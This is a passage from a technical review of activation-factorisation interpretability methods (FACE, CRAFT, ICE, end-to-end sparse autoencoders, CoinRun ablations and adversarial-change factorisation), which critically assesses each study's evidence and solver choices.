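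| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.166 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.296 |
| CelebA, ResNet-34 | 0.148 | 0.498 | 0.375 | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| CelebA, MobileNetV2 | 0.135 | 0.247 | 0.156 | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.022 |

FACE has the lowest divergence in every row, and ICE has the lowest squared error. The differences can change the predicted class. For COCO's "train" class, ResNet-34 predicted the correct class for 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions and all of FACE's.

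Bhusal and colleagues also ranked the components of each class by their Sobol index, which measures how much of the variation in the output comes from varying a component's coefficients. The deletion score is the average drop in accuracy as they removed the components one after another, starting with the most important. The insertion score is the average accuracy when they started with no components and added them back one after another in the same order. Higher is better for both scores.

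| | Insertion: ICE | CRAFT | FACE | Deletion: ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.916 | 0.886 | 0.974 | 0.346 | 0.646 | 0.882 |
| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.971 | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.906 | 0.764 | 0.974 | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.905 |
| CelebA, ResNet-34 | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.971 | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |
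| CelebA, MobileNetV2 | 0.858 | 0.960 | 0.978 | 0.385 | 0.592 | 0.649 |

FACE outperforms the other methods in every comparison, and its components sometimes differ from what people would expect. For "gray hair", CRAFT's leading component covers the hair, ICE's covers the forehead and FACE's covers facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features.

### Whether the divergence term made the difference

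The attribution of these gains to the divergence term is doubtful, at least on ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues repeated the factorisation for ResNet-34 with many values of λ:

| λ | Output divergence |
|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.302 |
| 0.1 | 0.420 |
| 1 | 0.476 |
| 10 | 0.466 |
| 10⁵ | 1.744 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.867 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.258 |

The stated setting for ImageNet and COCO is λ = 10⁻⁵. At that value, the divergence is the same to three decimal places as at λ = 10⁻²⁵, where the divergence term has practically no weight. If the code averages the divergence over crops, the term adds about 0.000003 to the objective at λ = 10⁻⁵, while the solver stops once the total changes by less than 0.001.

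The rise in divergence at larger λ points to a problem with the solver. Let E₁ and D₁ be half the squared error and the divergence of the best solution for λ₁, and let E₂ and D₂ be those for a larger λ₂. Each solution minimises its own objective, so E₁ + λ₁D₁ ≤ E₂ + λ₁D₂ and E₂ + λ₂D₂ ≤ E₁ + λ₂D₁. Adding these inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(D₂ − D₁) ≤ 0, so D₂ can't exceed D₁. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that matching the probabilities of 1,000 classes is hard for the optimisation. They may be right, but in that case the results at large λ reflect the solver's failure and are only weak evidence about the objective.

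The starting point had a much larger effect than small values of λ. For ImageNet's golf class, replacing a random start with one based on the SVD reduced the squared error from 0.74 to 0.44 and the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09. It also raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92, an increase larger than FACE's advantage over CRAFT in any row of the table. The large gap in squared error suggests that the randomly started runs stopped early or found poor local minima.

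FACE has a lower squared error than CRAFT in four of the six rows, even though CRAFT minimises only squared error. Both methods approximate A with a non-negative product of rank 25, so on the same matrix FACE's squared error can't be lower than the global minimum of CRAFT's objective. Either CRAFT's solver didn't reach that minimum, or the activations were prepared or measured differently for the two methods. In both cases, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence term.

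Some evidence suggests that the term can help. On CelebA with ResNet-34, Bhusal and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.021 for FACE with λ = 10⁵, compared with 0.110 for CRAFT. CelebA is an easy case, since predictions for four classes depend on only three differences between logits. But FACE's advantage over CRAFT in deletion was smallest there, at 0.03 and 0.06.

A second test replaced the term with the reversed divergence KL(q‖p) or with the squared error of the logits. On ImageNet this raised the output divergence from 0.220 to 0.279 and 0.315 respectively, which suggests that the term affected the result in that test. However, 0.220 and 0.302 are both results for ResNet-34 on 10,000 ImageNet images at rank 25, and they differ by four times FACE's advantage over CRAFT in the main comparison. A run with λ = 0 and everything else unchanged would show what the term contributes, but the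 sweep doesn't include one.

The insertion and deletion scores both depend on the classifier's accuracy on rebuilt activations, which the divergence term rewards, so they don't provide an independent check. If the classifier is only 40% accurate on the full reconstruction, as it was with CRAFT's for trains, the deletion score can't exceed 0.38, even with a perfect ranking of the components.

Bhusal and colleagues also report that FACE's explanations are simple, since a few components have most of the importance. They measure this with the Gini index, which for 25 components has a maximum of 0.96, reached only when one component has all the importance. On COCO with MobileNetV2, FACE's index is 0.949. The index is a weighted sum of the components' shares of importance, with a weight of 0.96 on the largest share and at most 0.88 on the others, so the leading component must have at least 86%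 of the total on average. Deleting it will therefore ruin the accuracy. This component may be close to the class's average activation pattern, which is roughly what the SVD-based start supplies as its first component. If so, it would tell a reader very little about which parts of a hot dog the network uses.

The paper's theoretical guarantee is Pinsker's inequality, under which the absolute differences between p and q sum to at most √(2 · KL(p‖q)). For a divergence of 0.302, the bound is 0.777, and the measured sum was 0.532. The bound is calculated from the achieved divergence, so it only restates that result in other units and gives no guarantee in advance.

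Bhusal and colleagues contrast this with squared error, which they say gives no control over the predictions. That claim is too strong for a fixed linear layer, where a small enough squared error guarantees a small divergence. By Hoeffding's lemma, the divergence is at most an eighth of the squared range of the logit changes, and hence at most ¼‖Jδ‖². This bound can be very loose when J is large, so there is still a good practical reason to measure the output.

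The paper includes no user study, so the evidence for FACE consists of its automatic scores. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that changing the objective might affect how well people understand the components.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on the output

Researchers have tested output objectives more thoroughly on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) drops the squared error and trains an end-to-end SAE to minimise output divergence plus an L1 penalty on the coefficients, while the language model stays frozen. The paper compares this SAE with an ordinary one on layer 6 of GPT2-small. The third SAE in the table also minimises squared errors in later layers.

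| Trained on | Active components per token | Components in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output divergence and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed fewer than half as many active components as the ordinary SAE for the same damage to the model's predictions, but it took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. Training the ordinary SAE on twice the data or with a larger dictionary didn't noticeably improve it, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the difference.

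The main objection to output divergence is that the rebuilt activations may produce the right output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Suppose the output is b₁ + b₂, the sum of two neurons in the next layer, and an input gives b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. If the rebuilt activations give b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1, the output divergence is zero, but a reader who traces the components forward will attribute the output to the wrong neuron.

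Braun and colleagues trained an end-to-end SAE that had much larger errors in later layers than an ordinary SAE, even though the two affected the model's loss equally. End-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds learned quite different components, which suggests that many different sets of components can produce nearly the same output.

Braun and colleagues designed their third SAE to address this. In the example, it would count the switch between b₁ and b₂ as a squared error of 2. Its errors in later layers were close to those of the ordinary SAE, different seeds led to similar components, and it needed only about half as many active components as the ordinary SAE. Matching later layers makes a false route less likely, but it again favours large activations in those layers. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage components with less functional importance.

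FACE can't use this remedy because it rebuilds the activations just before the final linear layer, which leaves no later hidden layers to match. It has to rely on the squared error at that layer to keep the reconstruction close to real activations.

Training on the network's output may only be necessary at the end. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) trained SAEs on squared error and added output divergence for only the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. Inserting an SAE increases the model's loss, and this final stage reduced that increase by 20–50%. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the method matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the training time, except for SAEs with 20 active components per token.

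Karvonen sets the weight of the divergence for each batch to the squared error divided by the divergence, so a squared error of 2 and a divergence of 0.01 give a weight of 200. The code must treat this weight as a constant when it computes gradients, because otherwise the weighted divergence reduces to the squared error. A fixed weight is hard to reuse across models, since the ratio between the two losses ranged from about 50 to 1,000 in his experiments.

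He also tried training on divergence alone. The model's loss on new text was almost the same, but the squared error was significantly worse. If two objectives lead to equally good predictions, keeping the squared error term seems sensible, because it leaves fewer ways to produce the same output through different activations.

Several quick corrections gave similar improvements, and combining them added little. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adjusts the language model around a fixed SAE, which improves the predictions but changes the model that the SAE was meant to explain. Karvonen found that even a rank-2 correction to the SAE's own weights captured more than half of the benefit of full fine-tuning. He concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a simple, easily corrected error. This somewhat weakens the claim that squared error wastes much of the dictionary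 on unimportant patterns, because such a small correction could hardly replace thousands of components.

Better predictions didn't consistently give more useful components. On SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, fine-tuning helped ReLU-based SAEs isolate concepts in single components but made them worse at removing spurious correlations from a classifier. For SAEs with a fixed number of active components, the changes were smaller and less consistent. Fully end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower than the others on several tests. Karvonen points out that they might still be more faithful to the model, because components that are easy to separate and interpret score higher on these tests, and the model's representations may be more entangled.

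Olmo and colleagues use the output without adding it to the loss. In their gradient SAE, an encoder computes a value z_j for each component, and only the k components with the highest scores stay active:

score_j = z_j + β · z_j · |h_j · g|

Here h_j is the value of component j, and g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activations. With the paper's setting of β = 100,000, a component with value 5 and a gradient of 0.00001 along its direction scores 10. A component with value 2 and a gradient of 0.0001 scores 22, so it stays active instead of the first. The SAE still trains on squared error, but it has to rebuild the activations from components that affect the loss.

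In GPT2-small, gradient SAEs did slightly less damage to predictions than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active components. Adding one of their components to the activations raised the probability of the words most associated with it by, on average, over five times as much as adding a component from an ordinary SAE. Three human raters found the components about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary SAEs, and found end-to-end components slightly harder. One disadvantage of gradient SAEs is that they require computing a gradient for every new input. Since the loss depends on the actual next token, the active components also depend partly on text that the model hasn't yet processed.

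The average divergence can be low even when a specific behaviour is damaged. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs designed to preserve the information that simple decoders can read from the activations. In GPT-2, their output divergence on ordinary text was 1% to 2.6% lower than that of SAEs trained on squared error. But with these SAEs, the model was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate at completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Anyone who wants to explain one behaviour should measure the divergence on inputs that involve it.

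### Writing the solver

A solver for NMF with output divergence needs these steps:

1. Freeze the later layers, and store A and the original probabilities P, with one row per input.
2. Fit a plain NMF with a library and use its W and H as the starting point.
3. Scale each row of H to unit length and multiply the matching column of W by its old length.
4. Run the later layers on WH to get the new probabilities Q, and compute the objective.
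5. Take a gradient step on W and H.
6. Replace any negative entries with zero.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until both the squared error and the divergence level off, then repeat step 3.

The gradient of the divergence with respect to the rebuilt logits is simply Q − P. If the later layers are a single linear layer with weights J, the gradients for step 5 are

gradient for W = (WH − A + λ(Q − P)J)Hᵀ

gradient for H = Wᵀ(WH − A + λ(Q − P)J)

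These are the gradients of plain NMF with one extra term, which is zero when the predictions agree. For deeper networks, automatic differentiation computes this term. The formulas sum the divergence over rows. If the code averages it over n rows instead, λ must be n times as large to have the same effect, so values of λ from different papers aren't directly comparable.

In a convolutional network, all 196 rows of an image usually contribute to one prediction, so the solver has to reconstruct them together. FACE avoids this by averaging each crop into a single row. In a language model, each token can influence the predictions for later tokens, so the user must decide whether to replace the activations of one token or of the whole text.

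Bhusal and colleagues take the gradient steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each entry. They prove that the objective never increases under ordinary gradient descent with small enough steps, but the proof doesn't cover Adam. Their runs took about 26 seconds for 1,500 images of one class on an older graphics card, so longer runs and several starting points should be practical.

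The scaling in step 3 matters because Adam moves all entries by roughly similar amounts. Suppose an entry of W is 1,000 and the matching entry of H is 0.001, so their product is 1. Adding 0.0005 to the entry of W hardly changes the product, but adding it to the entry of H raises the product to 1.5. Rescaling during a run makes Adam's stored averages out of date, so it is simplest to rescale only before and after the run.

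One should first run the solver with λ = 0 and compare its squared error with the library's on the same matrix. Starting from the library's solution, the custom solver should stay there or find a slightly better fit. It should also reach a similar error from the library's initial W and H. If it doesn't, any difference between FACE-style components and plain NMF may come from the solver. One can then raise λ gradually, starting each run from the previous solution. The divergence should fall and the squared error rise, and any other pattern means the solver is stuck.

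Another way is to alternate between an NMF library's updates and gradient steps. In *Learning end2end with a neural network*, jonnor asked how to train a network and an NMF together, and a PyTorch NMF library's author replied with a short example. The network supplies the coefficients, a multiplicative update improves the components, and then a gradient step on any chosen loss improves the network. This is easy to program, but if the two steps minimise different losses, each can undo some of the other's progress.

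If the solver adjusts a new image's coefficients to reduce the output divergence, it uses the network's prediction to find the components that are supposed to explain that prediction, so a low divergence is weaker evidence that they do. It is better to compute the coefficients from the activations alone, as CRAFT does, and measure the divergence afterwards. End-to-end SAEs automatically compute coefficients this way because their encoder receives only the activations.

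### Differentiating through a factorisation

Training could follow the same rule, so that the coefficients are always computed from the activations and only the components H are adjusted according to the output. The coefficients are then the solution of an optimisation problem that depends on H, so improving H requires knowing how that solution changes with H. The same calculation shows how a coefficient depends on the activations, and through them on the pixels of an image.

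For a fixed H, the positive coefficients of an input are the same as in an ordinary least-squares fit to their components alone. If H₊ contains those components, then

w₊ = aH₊ᵀ(H₊H₊ᵀ)⁻¹

and one can differentiate this formula directly. The other coefficients stay at zero under small changes.

Take the components (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) again, and the activations (1, 0, t). When t is below 0.5, only the first component is active and its coefficient stays at 0.5. When t is above 0.5, both components are active and the first coefficient is (2 − t)/3. The derivative of the first coefficient with respect to t therefore jumps from 0 to −1/3 at t = 0.5.

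*Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (2010) studies a related problem with penalties on the coefficients and shows that the derivative fails to exist only at such switches. It also proves that, under suitable assumptions, the overall training loss is still differentiable, so gradient methods can still be used.

The more mechanical way is to unroll the solver, treating each iteration as a network layer and applying automatic differentiation to all of them. This works even if the solver stops early, but the memory it needs grows with the number of iterations. *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning* (2021) compares several gradients computed this way. It argues that those with smaller error recover the true components better, and warns against choosing a gradient only because it converges quickly.

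Implicit differentiation needs only the final solution. At that solution, each coefficient is either zero or at a point where the slope of the squared error is zero. These conditions must still hold when A changes slightly, which gives a system of linear equations for the changes in W and H. The blog post *Backpropagation through the NMF block* explains how to solve this system with the Python library Jaxopt without storing the full matrix of derivatives.

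Implicit differentiation is only as accurate as the solution it starts from, so the solver must converge first. If W and H both change, the linear system has no unique solution unless their shared scale is fixed, for example by giving each row of H unit length.

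## What factorisation has shown in vision networks

The images that excite a component and the map of its coefficients show where it is active, but not whether the network uses it. Testing that requires changing the component and rerunning the rest of the network. Many of the best-known results rest only on inspecting such images and maps, including the neuron groups in GoogLeNet, the part maps of Deep Feature Factorization and most components from factorisations that couple several layers. Researchers have run intervention tests on components of single classes, on a network that plays CoinRun and on adversarial images.

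### Neuron groups and labelled parts

The groups in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* come from NMF with squared error, applied to one image at a time. In Olah and colleagues' experience, these groups seem more independent and more meaningful than groups found without the sign constraint, although they represent the activations less efficiently, but they give no measurements of this. They chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seem unusually meaningful, for reasons they were still investigating, so other networks may give less readable groups. They had checked many single neurons by generating images that excite them and by inspecting examples across the range of activations. The score of +3.75 for one group in the dog-and-cat picture is a gradient estimate, which could be tested directly by removing the group and measuring how far the Labrador score falls.

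Collins and colleagues compared their maps with outlines drawn by people. Their method, Deep Feature Factorization, also uses NMF with squared error, but on a stack of images with a common subject. For most examples, they factorised activations from the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and increased k by one at a time.

In pictures of a gymnast, a single component covered most of her body. With two components, the midsection separated from the limbs. With three, the arms separated from the legs, and with four, one component picked out the beam. NMF solves a separate problem for each number of components, so the new components needn't subdivide the previous ones. The nesting therefore probably reflects structure in the activations. The method also found sensible parts in pictures of pyramids and the Taj Mahal, neither of which is an ImageNet class.

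To score a map, Collins and colleagues turned it into a mask and divided the number of pixels in both the mask and the outline by the number in either. These are the percentages for whole objects with k = 1, next to the best of up to three specialised methods:

| | Elephants | Taj Mahal | Pyramids | Gymnast | Statue of Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialised method | 75 | 91 | 57 | 94 | 94 |
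| Deep Feature Factorization | 65 | 41 | 57 | 43 | 49 |
| With sharpened edges | 76 | 51 | 70 | 52 | 62 |

The paper describes its results as comparable with those of earlier methods, which is true for the elephants and the pyramids but generous for the rest. Some of the gap may come from the masks, which include only the pixels above the 75th percentile. That is about a quarter of the total, so an object that covers half of the pixels can't score above 50% even if the whole mask lies inside it.

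For larger k, a labelled part was automatically assigned to a component if the component's mask covered more than half of it. With three components, the elephants' back and head scored 46%, the torso 25% and the legs 21%. The average score was usually best with three to five components, partly because the labels become too coarse after that. For motorbikes, two components matched "wheel", one covering the top of the wheel and the other the bottom. Scores were similar across the VGG family but distinctly lower for ResNet-101, a deeper classifier with a different design.

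On PASCAL VOC 2007, a harder collection with 20 classes, they drew a box around the largest region of each map. The box matched a labelled object in 43.5% of cases, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier method. The rate was 65% for dogs but only 8% for chairs. In another test, they named the components for cows and horses after looking at only five of about 140 images. Cow heads then scored 45%, compared with 42% for a supervised model with built-in knowledge of body parts. Horse heads scored 31%, below the supervised model's 47%.

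These scores are good evidence that the activations separate parts people recognise. They don't show that the classifier needs a cow's legs to recognise a cow, since it could represent the legs and then give them no weight.

### Components for a whole class

ICE, the method in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), fits a separate NMF for each class. It minimises squared error on a matrix with one row for each grid position in the class's training images. CRAFT minimises the same error, but it enlarges image crops to the network's input size and uses one row for each crop.

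*CRAFT* criticises the earlier method, ICE, for treating grass at the bottom of an image as a different concept from grass at the top. This criticism is hard to reconcile with ICE's matrix, which doesn't record positions. A more important difference between the methods is that the activations of a crop can't depend on anything outside it, whereas a single grid position in a late layer can respond to much of the image.

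CRAFT selects images by the class the network predicted, so the components can also describe its mistakes. In one example, a ResNet50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential components seemed to stand for dirt and for the ski pants people wear when they clear snow. This explanation is plausible, but the component names come from looking at the crops.

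Some components mix several patterns. The usual explanation is that a classifier gradually merges everything in one class, so patterns that are separate in an earlier layer are mixed near the output. CRAFT therefore splits an unclear component recursively. It takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for that component, computes their activations in an earlier layer and factorises those. A user can repeat this on any resulting sub-component.

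In a test of whether the splitting helps, volunteers saw five crops from one class, four of which belonged to the same component, and had to find the odd one out. The 36 machine-learning experts succeeded in 70% of cases with the original components and 75% with the sub-components, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The 37 laypeople succeeded in 61% and 67% of cases respectively (p = 0.043). In a second test, volunteers placed a crop with its sub-component rather than with the parent about three quarters of the time. Any method that sorts a mixed group into similar-looking subgroups should do well on this second test, whether or not the network uses the distinction.

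### What people could do with the components

Zhang and colleagues showed each of 157 participants an image with one region highlighted and asked which of five sets of example pictures showed the same component. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored lower from their analysis.

| | NMF | k-means | PCA | p-value, NMF against k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
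| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | 0.019 |
| ResNet50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 1.00 |

NMF was clearly better than PCA in all three settings, but significantly better than k-means in only one. The display may have put PCA at a disadvantage because it highlighted only the regions with the highest coefficients, so participants never saw the negative end of each PCA component.

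The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, people who saw PCA components and people who saw NMF components both reported 78% confidence, but the PCA group was right 38% of the time and the NMF group 74%. A researcher's sense that they understand a component is therefore weak evidence that they do.

The task only required people to recognise a component. In the main user study of *CRAFT*, participants instead studied images together with the network's decisions and explanations, then predicted its decisions on new images. Their score was their accuracy divided by that of people who had received no explanations. The study's three tasks used a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, a classifier of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart, and a classifier that confuses two species of fox.

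| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE, which uses clustering | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best heat-map method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

On the husky and wolf task, CRAFT raised average accuracy from 62% to 94%. On the leaves task, it was only slightly better than ordinary heat maps. On the fox task, people with CRAFT's explanations were right 52% of the time, compared with 60% for people with none. No method beat that baseline in this task, which covered complex failures, where explanations would be most valuable.

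### Removing components and rerunning the network

Both methods also have tests that don't depend on human judgement. ICE factorises the activations of the last layer before the network averages over all positions and computes the class scores with a single linear layer. A component's effect on a class can therefore be calculated exactly, by multiplying its weights by the class's weights and adding up the products. Suppose a component has weights of 2 and 1 on two channels, and the class gives those channels weights of 0.5 and −1. The component contributes 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so it has no effect on this class however active it is.

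Zhang and colleagues then replaced the activations with WH and compared the predictions. PCA preserved the predictions best and k-means worst. NMF was nearly as good as PCA at small k, but the gap widened as k grew. With 30 or more components per class, classification accuracy on the rebuilt activations was 2–5% lower than the original network's for both PCA and NMF. The test considered only five candidate classes for each image, which makes it easier than choosing among all 1,000. Because PCA was best at preserving predictions but much worse on interpretability, neither measure can substitute for the other.

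CRAFT works at any layer with non-negative activations, where the effect of a component may depend on the others. To compute the Sobol index, it multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, runs the later layers and records how the score varies. The total index of component j is

S_j = (average variance of the score when only component j varies) / (variance when all components vary)

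where the average in the numerator runs over the settings of the other components. Let m₁ and m₂ be the random multipliers of two components. If the score is 3m₁ + m₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If it is m₁m₂, each index is 4/7, or about 0.57, and they add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. The index has no sign, so a score of 3m₁ − m₂ also gives 0.9 and 0.1, although the second component now counts against the class.

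To check the ranking, *CRAFT* uses a deletion test like the one Bhusal and colleagues later used for FACE. On more than 100,000 images, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with a ranking by directional derivatives, an older gradient-based method. The same held for components from PCA and ICA. This shows that the network's output depends on the components with high Sobol indices. The comparison somewhat favours these indices, because they are calculated by weakening components and the test removes components entirely.

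### Factorising attributions in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player has to get past buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. The CoinRun study trained a convolutional network to play it for about two billion time steps. The network takes a single frame of 64 × 64 pixels as input and returns a probability for each of nine actions. It also returns a value, which is an estimate of the chance of reaching the coin, with a small discount for the time this takes.

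They analysed the third of five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. First they applied NMF to the activations of a few thousand frames and named 16 components after the image patches that activated them most strongly. Some names are clear, such as "coin" and "step", and others are guesses, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The coin component also responded to a white square in the top left corner, which indicates that the player is running right at full speed. Because coins never appear on the left of the screen, the network can use position to distinguish the two signals, but the factorisation can't.

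They then computed attributions to the value with integrated gradients and factorised them. A positive attribution is "good news", meaning the pattern raises the estimated chance of success, and a negative one is "bad news". To avoid negative numbers, they gave each position two rows, one for the positive parts and one for the sizes of the negative parts. If two channels have attributions of 3 and −2, the rows are (3, 0) and (0, 2).

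Splitting attributions by sign into extra rows, rather than extra columns, makes the positive and negative attributions share the same components. If W₊ contains the coefficients of the positive rows and W₋ those of the negative rows, the rebuilt attributions are (W₊ − W₋)H. A channel whose attribution is sometimes positive and sometimes negative needs only one component instead of two. However, a component can't represent one of its channels having a positive attribution while another has a negative one at the same position. Extra rows are the natural choice for an interface that gives each type of object one colour.

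With k = 4, the components matched buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the player or enemies moving right. The researchers found these more relevant than the first four components of the activations. They credited the objective, because attribution reflects both what a neuron responds to and whether that response matters. The comparison is based on how the components look, but it is one of the few direct comparisons between Olah and colleagues' first and third targets.

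The interface helped them explain some of the network's mistakes. The value once rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. Another time, it dropped from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw. Other attributions were less clear, as the buzzsaw component sometimes had a positive and a negative attribution at neighbouring positions. The researchers suspect that correlations in the game cause this. If coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level and the value should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall.

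### Blinding the player to buzzsaws

The researchers tested two components by editing the network. Let h be a component scaled to unit length and a the vector of activations at one position. The edit replaces a with a − (a · h)h, which removes the part of a along h and leaves everything at right angles to h unchanged. They built this edit into the next layer's weights and ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels lost to each cause.

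| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw component | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy component | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw component made collisions with buzzsaws 34 times as common and left other failures practically unchanged. Removing the enemy component did not change buzzsaw failures. A general loss of skill can't explain this pattern, so the network uses these components for roughly what their names suggest. The study reports no measurable side effects, but the number of levels in which the player hit a right-moving enemy rose from 12 to 97 when the enemy component was removed. Enemies can turn round, so the player may have failed to notice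 some of them while they were still moving left.

Removing the buzzsaw component caused only 39% as many extra failures as making the buzzsaws invisible to the original network. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% at most before other abilities suffered. The researchers conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The percentage doesn't measure how much of the information the component carries, since a weak remaining signal may be enough to trigger a jump. But it does show that a component with a clear name and a strong, specific effect can still be only part of the mechanism.

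The edits provide less evidence about the benefits of grouping neurons, because the components were close to single channels and removing one was nearly the same as switching off one channel. In this layer, the factorisation mostly found the few channels out of 32 that mattered.

### Training levels and readable components

The same researchers studied when readable components appear. They trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number of levels. Two of the researchers independently judged eight components in each network. They counted a component as readable if it consistently picked out the same objects and its attributions made sense. The last two columns give the average and range of the four judgements for each number of levels.

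| Training levels | New levels completed | Readable components, average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels. A network trained on few levels can memorise them, and the components of one such network focused on irrelevant background objects. The researchers propose that readable features tend to appear if and only if the training data are varied enough at the same level of abstraction. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, but not the objects themselves or the rules of the game. The researchers easily found readable components only in the layer that detects objects.

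They call the hypothesis "highly unproven" and the ratings mainly illustrative. The raters didn't know how many levels a network had trained on, but they could partly guess it from the smoothness of the value curves. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which can exaggerate the trend. For one network trained on 100 levels, one rater found 53% of the components readable and the other 9%. The increase from 14% to over 80% is too large for such disagreements to explain easily, but it was measured in one game and one type of network.

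### Factorising adversarial changes

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a classifier misclassifies it. Mikriukov and colleagues attacked five classifiers with three methods that adjust the whole image and one that adds a visible patch, each time aiming for a chosen wrong class. They then subtracted the clean activations in a late layer from the attacked ones and factorised the difference with PCA and, after clipping negative values, with NMF with k = 3.

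Depending on the network and the attack, 0.3% to 11.5% of the PCA components accounted for half of the variance in the changes that attacks caused in activations. The paper concludes that an attack consists of a few meaningful directions. However, accounting for 90% of the variance took between 7.6% of the components (about 156, for patches in ResNet50) and 58.3% (almost 300, for the strongest attacks in ResNet18). It would help to know how concentrated the variance of ordinary activations is in the same layers.

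The NMF results have better support, because Mikriukov and colleagues tested how single components affect the network's output. They took the part of the attack that lies along one component, gradually added it to the clean activations and ran the remaining layers. For one or two of the three components, this raised the network's confidence in the attacker's class and lowered its confidence in the true one, though more slowly than the full attack. The third component usually supported the true class, which they think may result from the clipping. PCA components had weaker effects, possibly because centring removes the average change, which may be what pushes every image towards the attacker's class.

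Components from different attacks often pointed in similar directions if the attacks had the same target. For attacks on ResNet50 that aimed for "taxi", two groups of about 20 similar components each included components from attacks on images of vehicles, animals and fruit. Some similarity is expected because the activations came from the last block of ResNet50, which is followed only by averaging and a linear layer. Any change that raises the taxi score must therefore have a positive dot product with the same fixed weights. Similarity would be more surprising in an earlier layer.

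### Vision transformers

All the networks discussed so far are convolutional. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch as a token and combines information across tokens in every layer. A common design adds a class token that gathers the information used for classification.

Vision transformer activations can be negative, so plain NMF doesn't fit them. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses NMF for ResNets and semi-NMF for vision transformers. For each model, it cuts 100 images into 16 crops each. For the transformers, each row of the activation matrix A is the class token of one crop, so the coefficients show which crop contains a component but not where in the crop it is. Using different constraints also makes the two types of network harder to compare, because a difference between their components could come from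 the constraint.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) tests whether components still mark object parts in a transformer. Unlike NMF, its method learns only H. It fixes the coefficients with the help of language, so each component has a name from the start. On convolutional networks, the named components covered the right parts of objects. On the patch tokens of the transformer ViT-B/16, the reconstruction still worked, but the maps were diffuse and often followed the background or the object's outline. A few components defined by colour or texture, such as "yellow peel" on a banana, still covered the right parts.

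This result supports the early finding that a small number of components can rebuild a layer, but limits Collins and colleagues' finding that the components' maps mark parts. A likely cause is that tokens exchange information, so by a late layer the token for one patch may carry information about the whole image. The evidence is still thin because the examples come from four ImageNet classes and the method imposes names in advance. NMF-style components of the same tokens might therefore be easier to locate.

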